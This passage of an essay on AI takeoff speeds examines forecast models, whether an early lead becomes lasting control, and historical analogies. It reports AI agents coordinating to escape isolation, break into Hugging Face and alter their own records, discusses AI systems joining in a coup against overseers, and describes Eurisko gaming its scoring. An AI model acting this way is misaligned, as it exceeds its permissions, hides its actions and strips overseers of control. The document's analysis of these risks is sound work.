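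| Davidson and Houlden | Full automation of AI research onwards | 50% chance of at least 3 years' progress in 1 | After automation | r and the distance to the limits |
| AI 2027 forecast | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | About 1 year | Mostly in the last few months | Human-only time for each stage |
| AI Futures Model | Automated coding to superintelligence | About 3 years | Anywhere from months to many years | How quickly research taste improves |

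Progress is most concentrated in the AI 2027 forecast, where four-fifths of it, measured in years of human research, falls in the last fifth of the calendar time. Even there, the takeoff is slowest in its opening months. Davidson's compute-centric model follows a similar pattern over a longer period, with more progress in two years around 2040 than in decades of ordinary research. In the AI Futures Model's median case, research taste alone doesn't sustain the acceleration, so more of the gain has to come from additional chips and takes longer.

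The simulations are poor support for the claim that the early phase is decisive. They also don't test whether the leading project would stay ahead, because they model either that project alone or the economy as a whole and leave out competitors who might copy its methods.

Some of the disagreement arises because people measure different things. Cotra prefers to define takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. In the classic fast view she describes, physical technology barely changes while AI improves itself inside the data centre, then makes centuries' worth of progress within months or less. In the slow view, the self-improvement loop needs automated factories as well as automated research, so outsiders see changes earlier, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

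### Where the multipliers come from

Critics object that the speed-up multipliers are largely based on judgement. This is easy to check for the AI 2027 forecast because Kokotajlo and Lifland published their working. They estimated the multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder by multiplying guesses about the benefits of better use of chips, smaller experiments, fewer mistakes and more elaborate tests, with a deduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

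The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for a superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected it because it "feels too high" and used two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. To get 26, they started with researchers who work 30 times as fast with the same chips. They reduced the 30 to 7 to account for the shortage of chips, using informal polls to estimate the slowdown. They then multiplied by 3 for extra workers and by 2.5 for greater skill, and cut the result by roughly half for lack of diversity, an adjustment they called a wild guess.

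The figure for skill came from a survey of eight friends who were working or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The tenfold increase from 25 to 250 came from the same survey, which also influenced the final step to 2,000. The survey therefore affected every multiplier except the first, and none of the respondents had ever worked with the kind of AI system in question.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also left uncertainty about the multipliers out of the simulation, so even its very wide intervals are too narrow. Calendar time is inversely proportional to the multipliers, so if all of them were half as large, the ten-month path would take about 20 months. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also estimated how long the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent researcher would take. They expected humans to need 11.5 years without AI help, compared with 19 in the AI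 2027 forecast. Yet they expected the step to take a year with AI help, compared with about four months in AI 2027. Dividing the median time without AI help by the median time with it gives an average speed-up of about 12 for FutureSearch and more than 60 for Kokotajlo and Lifland.

Astral Codex Ten raises a related suspicion that people who build complex forecasts of AI's arrival reconsider their inputs whenever the answer looks absurd, until the result matches what people already believed. The post says this is less of a concern for takeoff speeds, because there was no settled opinion for Davidson to match. The criticism applies more to AI 2027. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the takeoff forecast helped space out the milestones but mainly explained the team's reasoning. The team finished the forecast fairly late, when changing the speed of takeoff in the story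 would have required a lot of rewriting.

The AI Futures Model is more detailed but has the same problem. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it and finds that one of them, which controls whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The paper presents a rival model with eight parameters. Having fewer parameters makes a forecast easier to check, but some of those that remain still represent quantities nobody has measured.

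The modellers accept much of this. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that their forecast relied substantially on intuition, and argued that any takeoff forecast must, because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. The AI Futures Project says that many of its new inputs are also guesses. It defends the exercise by arguing that a model makes those guesses explicit, so others can change them and see how the results change.

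That is a good defence of building the models, and it has been partly borne out. While revising their forecast of when AI would automate coding, the modellers found that they had not properly allowed for diminishing returns and that an error in the old model had exaggerated the help from early AI systems. Better modelling moved their dates more than new evidence did. The defence gives much less reason to trust a particular length of takeoff. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, and in December 2025 he expected little evidence on takeoff speed to appear over the following year. He thought that disputes about how to model it mattered more at that stage than better parameter values. He most wanted regular, high-quality studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, and would rather extrapolate their results than the time horizon.

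## Whether an early lead becomes lasting control

The simulations leave out competitors, so they don't show whether an early leader would stay ahead. Suppose two developers are on the same path, four months apart, and the first automates its research and begins to move ten times as fast. By the time the second reaches that point four months later, the first has made progress that would take 40 months at today's pace. From then on, both move at the new speed. The first is still four calendar months ahead, but the gap in capability is ten times what it was.

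The table multiplies other leads by other speed-ups. Each entry is the gap in months of progress at today's pace.

| Calendar lead | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 30 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 1.5 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 month | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 months | 12 | 40 | 120 |
| 12 months | 36 | 120 | 360 |

Ord thinks recursive self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely because the gap between the leader and its rivals keeps growing as long as progress keeps accelerating. In the 17-month example from Chan and colleagues, a four-month lead at first makes the leader's software less than twice as good as its rival's. When the leader completes its ninth doubling, the rival has completed about four and a half, so the leader's software is about 23 times as good.

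Copying shrinks the lead. If the rival needs four months to catch up by itself but the leader's methods leak after two weeks, the leader is effectively only two weeks ahead. At ten times the speed, that amounts to about five months of progress instead of 40. A leader that publishes all its methods immediately has no lead in methods, though it may still have more chips.

The gap also closes if the leader reaches a ceiling, because a rival on the same path reaches it four months later. A leader that wants lasting control has to use its advantage before then, for example to stop the rival from catching up.

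### How large a lead has to be

People usually credit Bostrom and Yudkowsky with the picture in which one project goes through an intelligence explosion alone and gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for world domination. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that this advantage could arise even without such an explosion. He assumed the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a phrase he had heard from Christiano, and gave at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI system could take over the world.

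He began with military history, using the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. From cases like these, he concluded that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the past three centuries. If progress is 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it is 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be.

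These are guesses, and he said he was no historian. Even if they are right, the required lead is large. In the table above, only a 12-month lead at 30 times today's speed reaches 30 years of progress. But AI already improves much faster than warships did, so a year of AI progress may be worth more than a year of naval progress, though nobody has a good way to convert one into the other.

The usual objection is that, to stay ahead, the leader would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo argued that it wouldn't, because it can use everyone else's published ideas as well as its own secret ones. Suppose the world publishes 100 useful ideas a year, the leading project develops 10 more in secret, and the second project develops 8. The leader gains 110 ideas and its rival gains 108, so the lead grows even though the leader produces only a small fraction of the total.

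He expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the takeoff and live on money from investors or governments. He thought spies and leaks would not become 10 or 100 times more effective, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same as now. A company is also much less leaky than a whole economy, such as Britain's, which failed to keep its early industrial technology at home. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb. In his scenario, a one-year lead narrows to six months. He equated this with a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but multiplying six months by 10 to 100 gives only 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below his own threshold.

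Rivals might join forces, but Kokotajlo thought they would find it hard to pool AI research, since much of it depends on rare, talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would just be another project with a decisive advantage. That is true by his definition, but he thereby concedes that a coalition could hold the advantage. Most people would worry less about a broad alliance of countries holding such power than about one company holding it.

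### The mistake in the slow-takeoff argument

Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explaining that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate down a slip road three seconds apart, the distance between them grows but they stay three seconds apart, as in the arithmetic at the start of this section. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars equally, the distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks a lot.

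The share of progress that stays private matters as much as the speed-up, because published research helps every developer. Suppose again that two developers are four months apart and that progress becomes ten times faster for everyone, but nearly all of it comes from published discoveries. The leader is still ahead by about four months of progress at the old pace, which its rival can now cover in about 12 days. If both had made all their progress in secret, the gap would have grown to 40 months of progress at the old pace, and the rival would have needed four months to cover it.

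His correction weakens the case for a winner much more in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. If thousands of organisations contribute to a gradual acceleration, most of the speedup benefits everyone. In a software intelligence explosion inside one company, the company's own AI systems do most of the research, and it doesn't need to publish the results. He still thought that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company to win.

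A reader asked him whether the power to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. He answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". The question matters because the two measures move in opposite directions in his example. He knew of no data showing which one had decided past conflicts.

Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that, instead of fighting the state, a company could take over the government from inside by lobbying and activism with the help of AI, and that the company's own AI systems might already have taken over the company. For a takeover from inside, a lead over the officials the company is trying to influence may matter more than a lead over rival firms.

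### How quickly rivals copy now

Hanson expects innovations to leak between firms. A partial measure of this is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models, whose developers control access. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, slightly longer than the three months Epoch found for January 2023 to October 2025. The 2026 lag is six months if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's.

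Other measurements give similar figures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months on METR's time horizon, though Mozilla campaigns for open models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a lag of four to seven months on hacking and related skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. At least under present conditions, a leader with a secret method can therefore expect others to reach its current level within a year, and perhaps much sooner.

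However, a short lag in time can still mean a large gap in capability. Over the same five months of 2026, Epoch AI found an average difference of 8 points on its capability index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best closed model by then scored 60. Capability at the frontier rises in jumps, so a follower can be close to the previous leading model but far behind the newest.

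The gap may also be wider than it appears on public tests. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A likely reason is that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public tests. Closed laboratories also withhold some of their strongest models, so outsiders can't test them.

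Faster progress would widen the capability gap that any remaining lag produces. At Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months, closed models can currently handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, because the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If it doubled ten times as fast and the lag stayed the same, closed models would be eight doublings ahead and could handle tasks about 250 times as long. Hanson's side can fairly reply that the lag could shrink. AI systems that do research could also reverse-engineer a rival's product, and followers have the advantage of knowing that such a product is possible.

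How much rivals could copy depends on what the leader lets them see. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to publish its weights for free within weeks. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* described the model as only slightly less capable than the latest American ones. The article also reports complaints that Chinese laboratories train their systems on the output of American ones, a practice known as distillation. This requires access to the stronger model. If a company kept its best system for internal research, its rivals could not distill it and would have to rely on theft, departing staff or their own discoveries.

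By late 2026, there were signs that followers could fall further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter American rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation might widen the Chinese lag to as much as nine months. It also reports that the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for the best American model. But Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the same Chinese model was only 93 days behind on 3 December.

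The chip rules also show that a lead can depend on computing power as well as ideas. A thief who steals a finished model gets the leader's AI researchers but not the chips to run them. With a tenth of the leader's chips, the thief can run a tenth as many researchers.

### From software to power

A developer 40 months ahead in software still has to turn that lead into power over people and territory, and the slow physical steps could erase most of it. Suppose a new weapon needs a factory that takes two years to build. The leader starts building, and a rival four calendar months behind reaches the same design 20 months before the leader's factory opens. If the rival can build as fast, its own factory opens four months after the leader's, so the 40-month gap has shrunk back to four.

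Some forms of power don't need new factories. Chan and colleagues give the example of cyberspace, where a state might turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one. An attack on a power grid or a command network can use computers that already exist. Defenders can use AI too, so they might keep pace with attackers in a mostly digital field, although organisations could be slow to install software fixes. The lead may also be larger in this field than elsewhere. Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in general ability, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

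Biology favours the attacker more clearly, because a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. But an attacker that can do enormous damage can't necessarily govern. A leader that disabled its rivals' networks would still need police, soldiers and officials to keep enforcing its wishes.

Rulers' need for other people's cooperation has been one of the main obstacles to permanent rule by a small group, and AI could weaken it. Chan and colleagues note that automating important functions of the state would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. They expect this in the longer run, so it better supports the claim that control would last than the claim that a group would gain it in the opening months. A group with secret access to the best systems could start sooner by using them to persuade key decision-makers.

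### Rivals who act first

Besides doing its own research, a rival government that expects to lose could sabotage the leader's data centres or threaten an attack. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead gives rivals a reason to act pre-emptively, citing *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. A government might think the stakes justify large risks. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on that paper, thezvi explains that if AI can do most work, a country's capacity to run AI becomes a main source of economic strength, even if nobody gains full military dominance. He lists drone swarms and decisive cyber weapons among the military possibilities.

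This is a serious objection to the idea that a leader could quietly turn a lead into control. The leader needs time to do so, and its rivals can use that time against it. But they first have to notice what is happening. Companies use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them, and Chan and colleagues think that much of AI research could become automated without outsiders knowing. Since most of the speed-up in their 17-month example comes near the end, a government that waited for clear proof might have only weeks to respond.

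A government that acted pre-emptively might attack on a false alarm. Pre-emption could therefore stop any one party from winning, but an unplanned war could still decide the outcome in the opening months. Chan and colleagues suggest that states should make clear in advance whether and how they would deter a rapid expansion of automated research, and should share reports of incidents. These measures are much easier to agree on before anyone is ahead.

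### When the AI system gains control

If the AI system itself gains control, a rival four months behind offers little protection. The relevant lead is then the system's lead over the people supervising it. Suppose a thorough safety review takes three months and development continues in the meantime. At today's pace, the findings would be three months out of date when the review ends. If progress were ten times faster, they would miss the equivalent of 30 months of progress at today's pace. Close competition could make this worse by giving developers a reason to skip the review.

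People would also lose some of their ability to supervise as they withdrew from the research. Chan and colleagues argue that people would have fewer chances to notice problems and less of the expertise needed to fix them. Spreading the technology among many firms protects against a dominant company but might not help with this loss of oversight, because firms that copied from one another could also copy a hidden flaw. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo imagines powerful AI systems joining together in something like a coup, which would not require any one project to be far ahead.

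Chan and colleagues report that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on hacking tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got on to the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Separate copies of a system can evidently cooperate to get round their operators' restrictions. The agents did not gain lasting control of anything, and investigators later reconstructed much of what had happened, though a more capable system might leave less evidence.

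The best reply is that AI could also speed up safety research and supervision. If AI development became ten times faster but a review took nine days instead of three months, people would be no worse off than they are now. Chan and colleagues consider this possible, but they describe reliable supervision by AI as an unsolved problem and report that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

Developers can slow down their own system, an option they lack against a competitor. Ord mentions compulsory pauses at set levels of ability and limits on monthly capability growth. Each pause uses up part of the lead over rivals who don't pause. A developer four months ahead could complete one three-month review before the next company caught up, but not two.

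## Past predictions that an opening phase would decide the outcome

Long before AI was a concern, governments predicted that the first weeks of a war or the first years of a new technology would determine what followed. Many of those predictions are now old enough to check. Each prediction combined two claims, that the early gains would come quickly and that they would decide the outcome, and either claim could be wrong even if the other was right.

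### The bomber

In *A Fear for the Future*, a speech to the House of Commons on 10 November 1932, the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that "the bomber will always get through". Some later accounts, such as Penley's *Early Radar History*, describe him as prime minister at the time, but he was Lord President of the Council and leader of the largest party in the government. Airminded (2007), a history blog, describes the office of Lord President as a cabinet-level post with no major duties.

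Baldwin expected bombers to hit any town within reach of an airfield in the first five minutes of a war. He thought the outcome would then depend on whose morale broke first. He argued that defenders had far too much sky to search. He expected bombers to fly about four miles up, so the air above an area five miles square would contain 100 cubic miles, and in cloud a fighter pilot could pass close to a bomber without seeing it. He concluded that the only defence was to "kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy", and he predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation.

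He made this forecast hoping to prevent it from coming true. He wanted countries with air forces to investigate whether they could abolish those forces and control civil aviation, since airliners could also carry bombs.

The technical part of his forecast was reasonable in 1932. *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's air defences, explains that in 1918 fighters could wait until raiders crossed the coast before taking off. Bombers had since doubled their speed, so fighters now had to take off while the raiders were still at sea, where nobody could reliably detect them. The army experimented with concrete mirrors that collected the sound of engines, but the results were disappointing, and noise from a passing milk cart spoiled one demonstration. Without early warning, the air force would have had to keep fighters on constant patrol, which would soon have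 worn out its squadrons.

The idea that Germany would start a war with a "knock-out blow" from the air had weaker support. According to the same official history, it rested more on speculation than on evidence of German plans.

Titmuss (1950), in *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of the official history of wartime social policy, traced Britain's official forecasts of air-raid casualties to a few German raids in 1917 and 1918. The Air Staff used those raids to estimate in 1924 that each ton of bombs would cause 50 casualties. Whenever it later raised its estimate of the tonnage Germany could drop, officials multiplied the new figure by 50. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the 50 had come from.

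That year, the Committee of Imperial Defence assumed that a 60-day attack might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At 50 casualties a ton, this implies 600 tons of bombs a day. The Air Raid Precautions Department later raised the estimate to 72 casualties a ton because of reports from Barcelona, where 42 tons of bombs had apparently caused 3,000 casualties in March 1938.

The government planned for these numbers. The Home Office expected to bury the dead in mass graves, because coffins would have needed 20 million square feet of timber a month. London's police commissioner asked for 17,000 troops to control the crowds fleeing the city and prevent panic at stations. A committee of psychiatrists thought mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which implied three to four million cases in the first six months.

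The table compares the forecasts with what happened, mainly using figures from Titmuss's *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of the same history.

| | Forecast | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed in Britain | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Fewer from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |
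| People bombed out of their homes | Largely overlooked | About 2.25 million by June 1941 |

British planners had feared that bombing would kill 600,000 civilians in their country in two months, or 10,000 a day. In September 1940, when the heavy night raids on London began, bombing killed about 6,700 civilians, or roughly 220 a day. The historian Richard Overy estimates that bombing killed around 600,000 European civilians from 1939 to 1945.

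The forecasters had overestimated both the tonnage Germany would drop and the number of people each ton would kill or injure. They multiplied the two, so the errors compounded. Errors can compound in the same way in simulations of AI takeoff that multiply several guesses.

### What stopped the knock-out blow

Baldwin's argument about the volume of the sky no longer applies if defenders know where the bombers are. The radio scientist Robert Watson-Watt suggested detecting aircraft by their radio echoes. According to Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration*, officials at once proposed a grant of £10,000 if a demonstration showed the idea was feasible. The test took place at Daventry on 26 February 1935, little more than two years after Baldwin's speech, and used a Heyford bomber and a BBC radio transmitter. IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British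 radar* (2015) treats it as the precursor of British radar.

By the summer of 1940, Britain had 20 long-range radar stations and another 30 to detect low-flying aircraft. World History Encyclopedia's *Dowding System* gives the long-range stations a reach of 60 to 100 miles. A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour would take 18 to 30 minutes to cover that distance, which gave fighters time to take off and climb. According to RAF Museum's *RADAR*, the warning also made continuous patrols unnecessary. By then the air force also had the Hurricane and the Spitfire, which were much faster than the fighters of 1932.

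The public could not have known how quickly the forecast was going out of date. In March 1936 an MP asked Baldwin, by then prime minister, whether new defences had disproved his claim. Hansard's *Air Defence* records that he said there had been valuable progress, but that it was not in the public interest to disclose the details. When the same MP asked about press reports of an "invisible curtain" against aircraft, Baldwin advised members to treat such stories with great reserve.

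However, radar didn't stop most of the bombers. The long-range stations faced out to sea, so observers on the ground had to track raiders once they crossed the coast. In September 1940 the Germans switched to night raids, and fighters achieved little against them at first. Baldwin's claim that bombers would get through was closer to the truth than his reputation suggests.

His larger mistake was to assume that the bombers would decide the war once they got through. Shelters saved many lives, and moving even a few miles from the centre of London greatly reduced the danger. People also kept their nerve. The Spectator (1950), reviewing Titmuss's history, reported that the first official evacuation moved only 45% of the expected number of people and that psychiatrists' consulting rooms were deserted when the raids began.

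The forecast was also wrong about speed. The mass attack on London began a year into the war, not in its first five minutes. The delay gave Britain time to improve its defences and evacuate many children.

Planners did, however, underestimate the damage to housing and the number of people who would lose their homes. In large cities, a ton of high explosive made about 80 people temporarily homeless and another 35 permanently so. The details planners left out reduced the number of deaths but made homelessness a huge problem, which they had barely considered.

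### Six weeks to defeat France

In 1914 the German war plan depended on defeating France in about six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. The opening went almost as fast as planned, and by early September German troops were close to Paris. But they had marched a long way from their railheads, while the French could move reserves by rail. French and British forces counter-attacked on the Marne and drove the Germans back. By November, trenches ran from the North Sea to Switzerland, and the war lasted another four years.

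Germany's early gains shaped the war but didn't decide who would win. Germany held most of Belgium and an important industrial region of France, so the Allies had to keep attacking to recover them.

Some leaders had doubted the forecast all along. In 1905 Helmuth von Moltke, who commanded the German army in 1914, warned the Kaiser that a war with France would be a long struggle that no single battle could decide. The historian Stig Förster has used such evidence to argue that German leaders gambled on a short war without really being confident of one, even though their plan needed a quick victory.

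### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. Estimates of how long its monopoly would last varied widely. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, estimated in 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. A few weeks later, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

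Bush and Conant were right largely for the reasons they had in mind, which were that other countries had capable physicists and that the basic science was no secret. Espionage also helped the Soviet programme.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) estimates that the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. Over the previous thousand years, explosives had improved only from about half the power of TNT to twice its power. Yet the nuclear monopoly did not give the United States lasting control. It had only 13 bombs in mid-1947, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite the monopoly.

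Nobody knows what would have happened if the United States had tried harder to turn its lead in atomic weapons into control. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted it to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of these weapons, but the government did not try this. The case shows that a country in the lead may choose not to use decisive weapons, or may have too few of them, but it is much weaker evidence that a decisive advantage can't exist.

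### Mars by the 1980s

The first Moon landing, in July 1969, came twelve years after the first satellite. Two months later, a task group appointed by President Nixon proposed a large space station, a base on the Moon and a crewed expedition to Mars in the 1980s. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun planned to put people on Mars in 1982. But Nixon approved little of the task group's plan apart from the space shuttle, and the last Apollo astronauts left the Moon in December 1972.

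Engineers could probably have gone much further, but NASA's share of federal spending fell from a peak of over 4% in 1966 to about 1% by the mid-1970s. Moon landings earned no money to pay for more landings, so the programme had no feedback loop to sustain it through the cuts. Forecasters had extrapolated a technical trend that depended on politicians continuing to fund it. Their prediction was badly wrong about speed, but whether people will eventually settle in space remains open.

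### Eurisko's early wins

Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University, was the closest early parallel to recursive self-improvement. It used rules of thumb, called heuristics, to find promising ideas. It could also apply these rules to the rules themselves, and so change how it searched.

In 1981 Lenat used Eurisko to design a fleet for a national tournament of the science-fiction war game Traveller, and its slow, heavily armed ships won. The organisers changed the rules, but Lenat won with Eurisko again in 1982, then stopped competing. He ran the program overnight and removed its bad ideas in the morning, and he credited himself with about 60% of the first victory.

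The improvements did not keep compounding. One rule earned a high score by adding its own name to the list of creators of other successful rules. Lenat came to think that his earlier program AM, which had rediscovered many ideas in elementary mathematics, had benefited from a programming language in which a small change to a short program often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics. As AM moved away from its starting concepts, fewer changes produced useful results. In 1984 he turned to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, because he thought programs like Eurisko had too little knowledge to keep learning.

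In Yudkowsky's chain reaction analogy, Eurisko's k was below 1. A program from the early 1980s is weak evidence of what k would be for current systems, but it shows that a self-improvement loop can produce impressive first results shortly before its gains run out.

The table sets out where each forecast failed.

| Forecast | What the opening was to decide | How soon | What intervened | Failed on |
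|---|---|---|---|---|
| German victory over France, 1914 | The war in the west | About six weeks | Railways, reserves and trenches | Effect |
| The bomber, 1932 | Whether a country could keep fighting | Minutes to weeks | A late start, radar, fighters, shelters and steady nerves | Speed and effect |
| A long atomic monopoly, 1945 | The balance of power | Up to 20 years before a rival caught up | Soviet science, espionage and few American bombs | Length of lead and effect |
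| Settlement after Apollo, 1969 | Whether people would live beyond Earth | Mars by the 1980s | Budget cuts | Speed |
| Eurisko, 1981 | Whether a program could keep improving its methods | No fixed date | Gamed scores and fewer useful changes | Effect |

In every case except the bomber, the opening gains were real and arrived roughly on time. People were wrong to assume that those gains would continue or lead to something larger. An observer who confirmed the early gains in August 1914 or July 1969 would have learned very little about what came next.

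### Armstrong's friction argument

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued that forecasts based on a simple, powerful model usually run into delays and obstacles that the model leaves out. He called this "generalised friction", and his examples were the bomber, the space programme and failed early predictions about AI. He applied the idea to the prediction that a self-improving AI would rapidly gain great power.

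Nobody could have predicted radar in detail, but Armstrong thought forecasters should have expected some countermeasure to the bomber, because thousands of able opponents had reason to find one. He argued that the bomber's power depended on a particular strategic situation, and that such situations are easier to change than to preserve.

A feedback loop works only if every part keeps working, so an unmodelled detail, like any random change, is more likely to break the loop than strengthen it. Armstrong imagined an alien telling physicists before the first chain reaction that their theory of fission was badly wrong. They should then have been less confident that the reaction would work, even without knowing what the mistake was.

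He still thought a fast and deadly takeoff was likely enough to deserve a lot of effort. But he gave more weight to slower takeoffs, and therefore to precautions that would be useless in a very fast one, such as preparing people to respond once they understand the systems better.

The point about opponents depends on how much time they have. Britain took more than seven years after Baldwin's speech to build the air defences of 1940. A German knock-out blow in 1933 would have come before radar existed. Opponents of a leading AI developer might have a year or less, so the bomber case supports Armstrong only if takeoff is fairly slow or if AI speeds up the defenders' work too.

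The point about details depends on how close the loop is to failing. In the worked example of software progress, r, the returns to research effort, was 1.39. A surprise that lowered r by 0.5 would bring it below 1 and end the acceleration, while one that raised it by 0.5 would only speed up the explosion. In that case, surprises do more to prevent an explosion than to cause one, as Armstrong says. But if r is really 0.8, bad surprises change little, and a good one could start an unexpected explosion. Published central estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, so we can't tell from his argument which way to adjust.

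### Replies to the argument

The nuclear chain reaction is an obvious counterexample, and Armstrong raised it himself. Physicists predicted a feedback loop, and in 1942 Fermi's pile behaved as they expected. Armstrong answered that the physicists had a well-tested theory, which also gave them good reason not to expect surprises. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI research. This is a good answer, but it means the argument depends on our ignorance about AI, and the failed predictions about bombers and Moon bases don't add much to it.

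Missiles later did much of what people had expected of bombers. When the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957, the minimum time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, by Grace's figures. Armstrong accepted that Baldwin's prediction works well if we replace "bomber" with "missile". On this view, friction delayed the predicted outcome by a quarter of a century and changed which weapon brought it about.

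Nuclear weapons also changed what counts as a good defence, because a defence that works against a long campaign may be useless when a single success is decisive. Suppose defenders shoot down 5% of the bombers in every raid. After 30 raids, only 21 of every 100 bombers are left, which would ruin an air force that needs years of ordinary bombing to win. But if each bomber carries a nuclear weapon, the 95 that get through in the first raid are enough to win.

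One reader used Armstrong's reasoning about opponents to argue against him. If people should have expected an answer to the bomber, they should also have expected one to the missile, and had even more reason to look for it. No country has yet built a defence that could reliably stop a large missile attack. Opponents have mostly relied on the threat of retaliation, the remedy Baldwin described in 1932. This threat has helped prevent nuclear war, but it hasn't restored protection from the missile.

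Another reader objected that intelligent agents produce good surprises as well as bad ones. Someone who had watched life evolve for a billion years would have been wrong to expect early human brains to be less useful than they seemed just because things rarely go to plan. Humans searched for the best opportunities and ignored the rest. A self-improving AI could likewise test many changes and keep only those that helped.

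Armstrong granted the point but thought it made little practical difference, because people would be just as badly off whether a hostile AI took over in five minutes or 30. That reply works for someone who already expects a takeover within the hour, but a good surprise could matter a lot to someone who expects one to take ten years.

Selection also requires a reliable test for improvement. Eurisko searched for favourable surprises, and one it found was a way for a rule to take credit for other rules' work. In AI research today, developers can easily recognise a faster training program, but not better judgement about research. The reply is therefore strongest for the parts of AI development that developers can easily measure.

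### What hand-picked failures can prove

Armstrong used the examples that came most readily to mind, and the cases above have the same weakness. They show that opening phases can fail to decide outcomes and suggest how this happens, but we can't use them to estimate how often it happens, because they aren't a random sample of forecasts.

Cases that point the other way are easy to find. In 1940 the German army defeated France in about six weeks, the time it had planned for in 1914. In a few hours on the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, which largely decided a war that lasted six days. A writer who began with these two examples could make a decisive opening attack look typical.

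Hindsight also affects which forecasts people remember. Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) found that British newspapers of the 1930s did not widely quote Baldwin's famous sentence. The sentence probably owes much of its fame to later writers who knew how the war turned out. Successful forecasts are less memorable because they soon look obvious.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) makes a related point about arguments from human psychology. The fact that many people had wrongly believed they could fly would have been a poor reason to bet against the Wright brothers. A bad record among forecasters should lower our confidence in the next forecast, but we still have to examine the technology itself.

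### A better base rate

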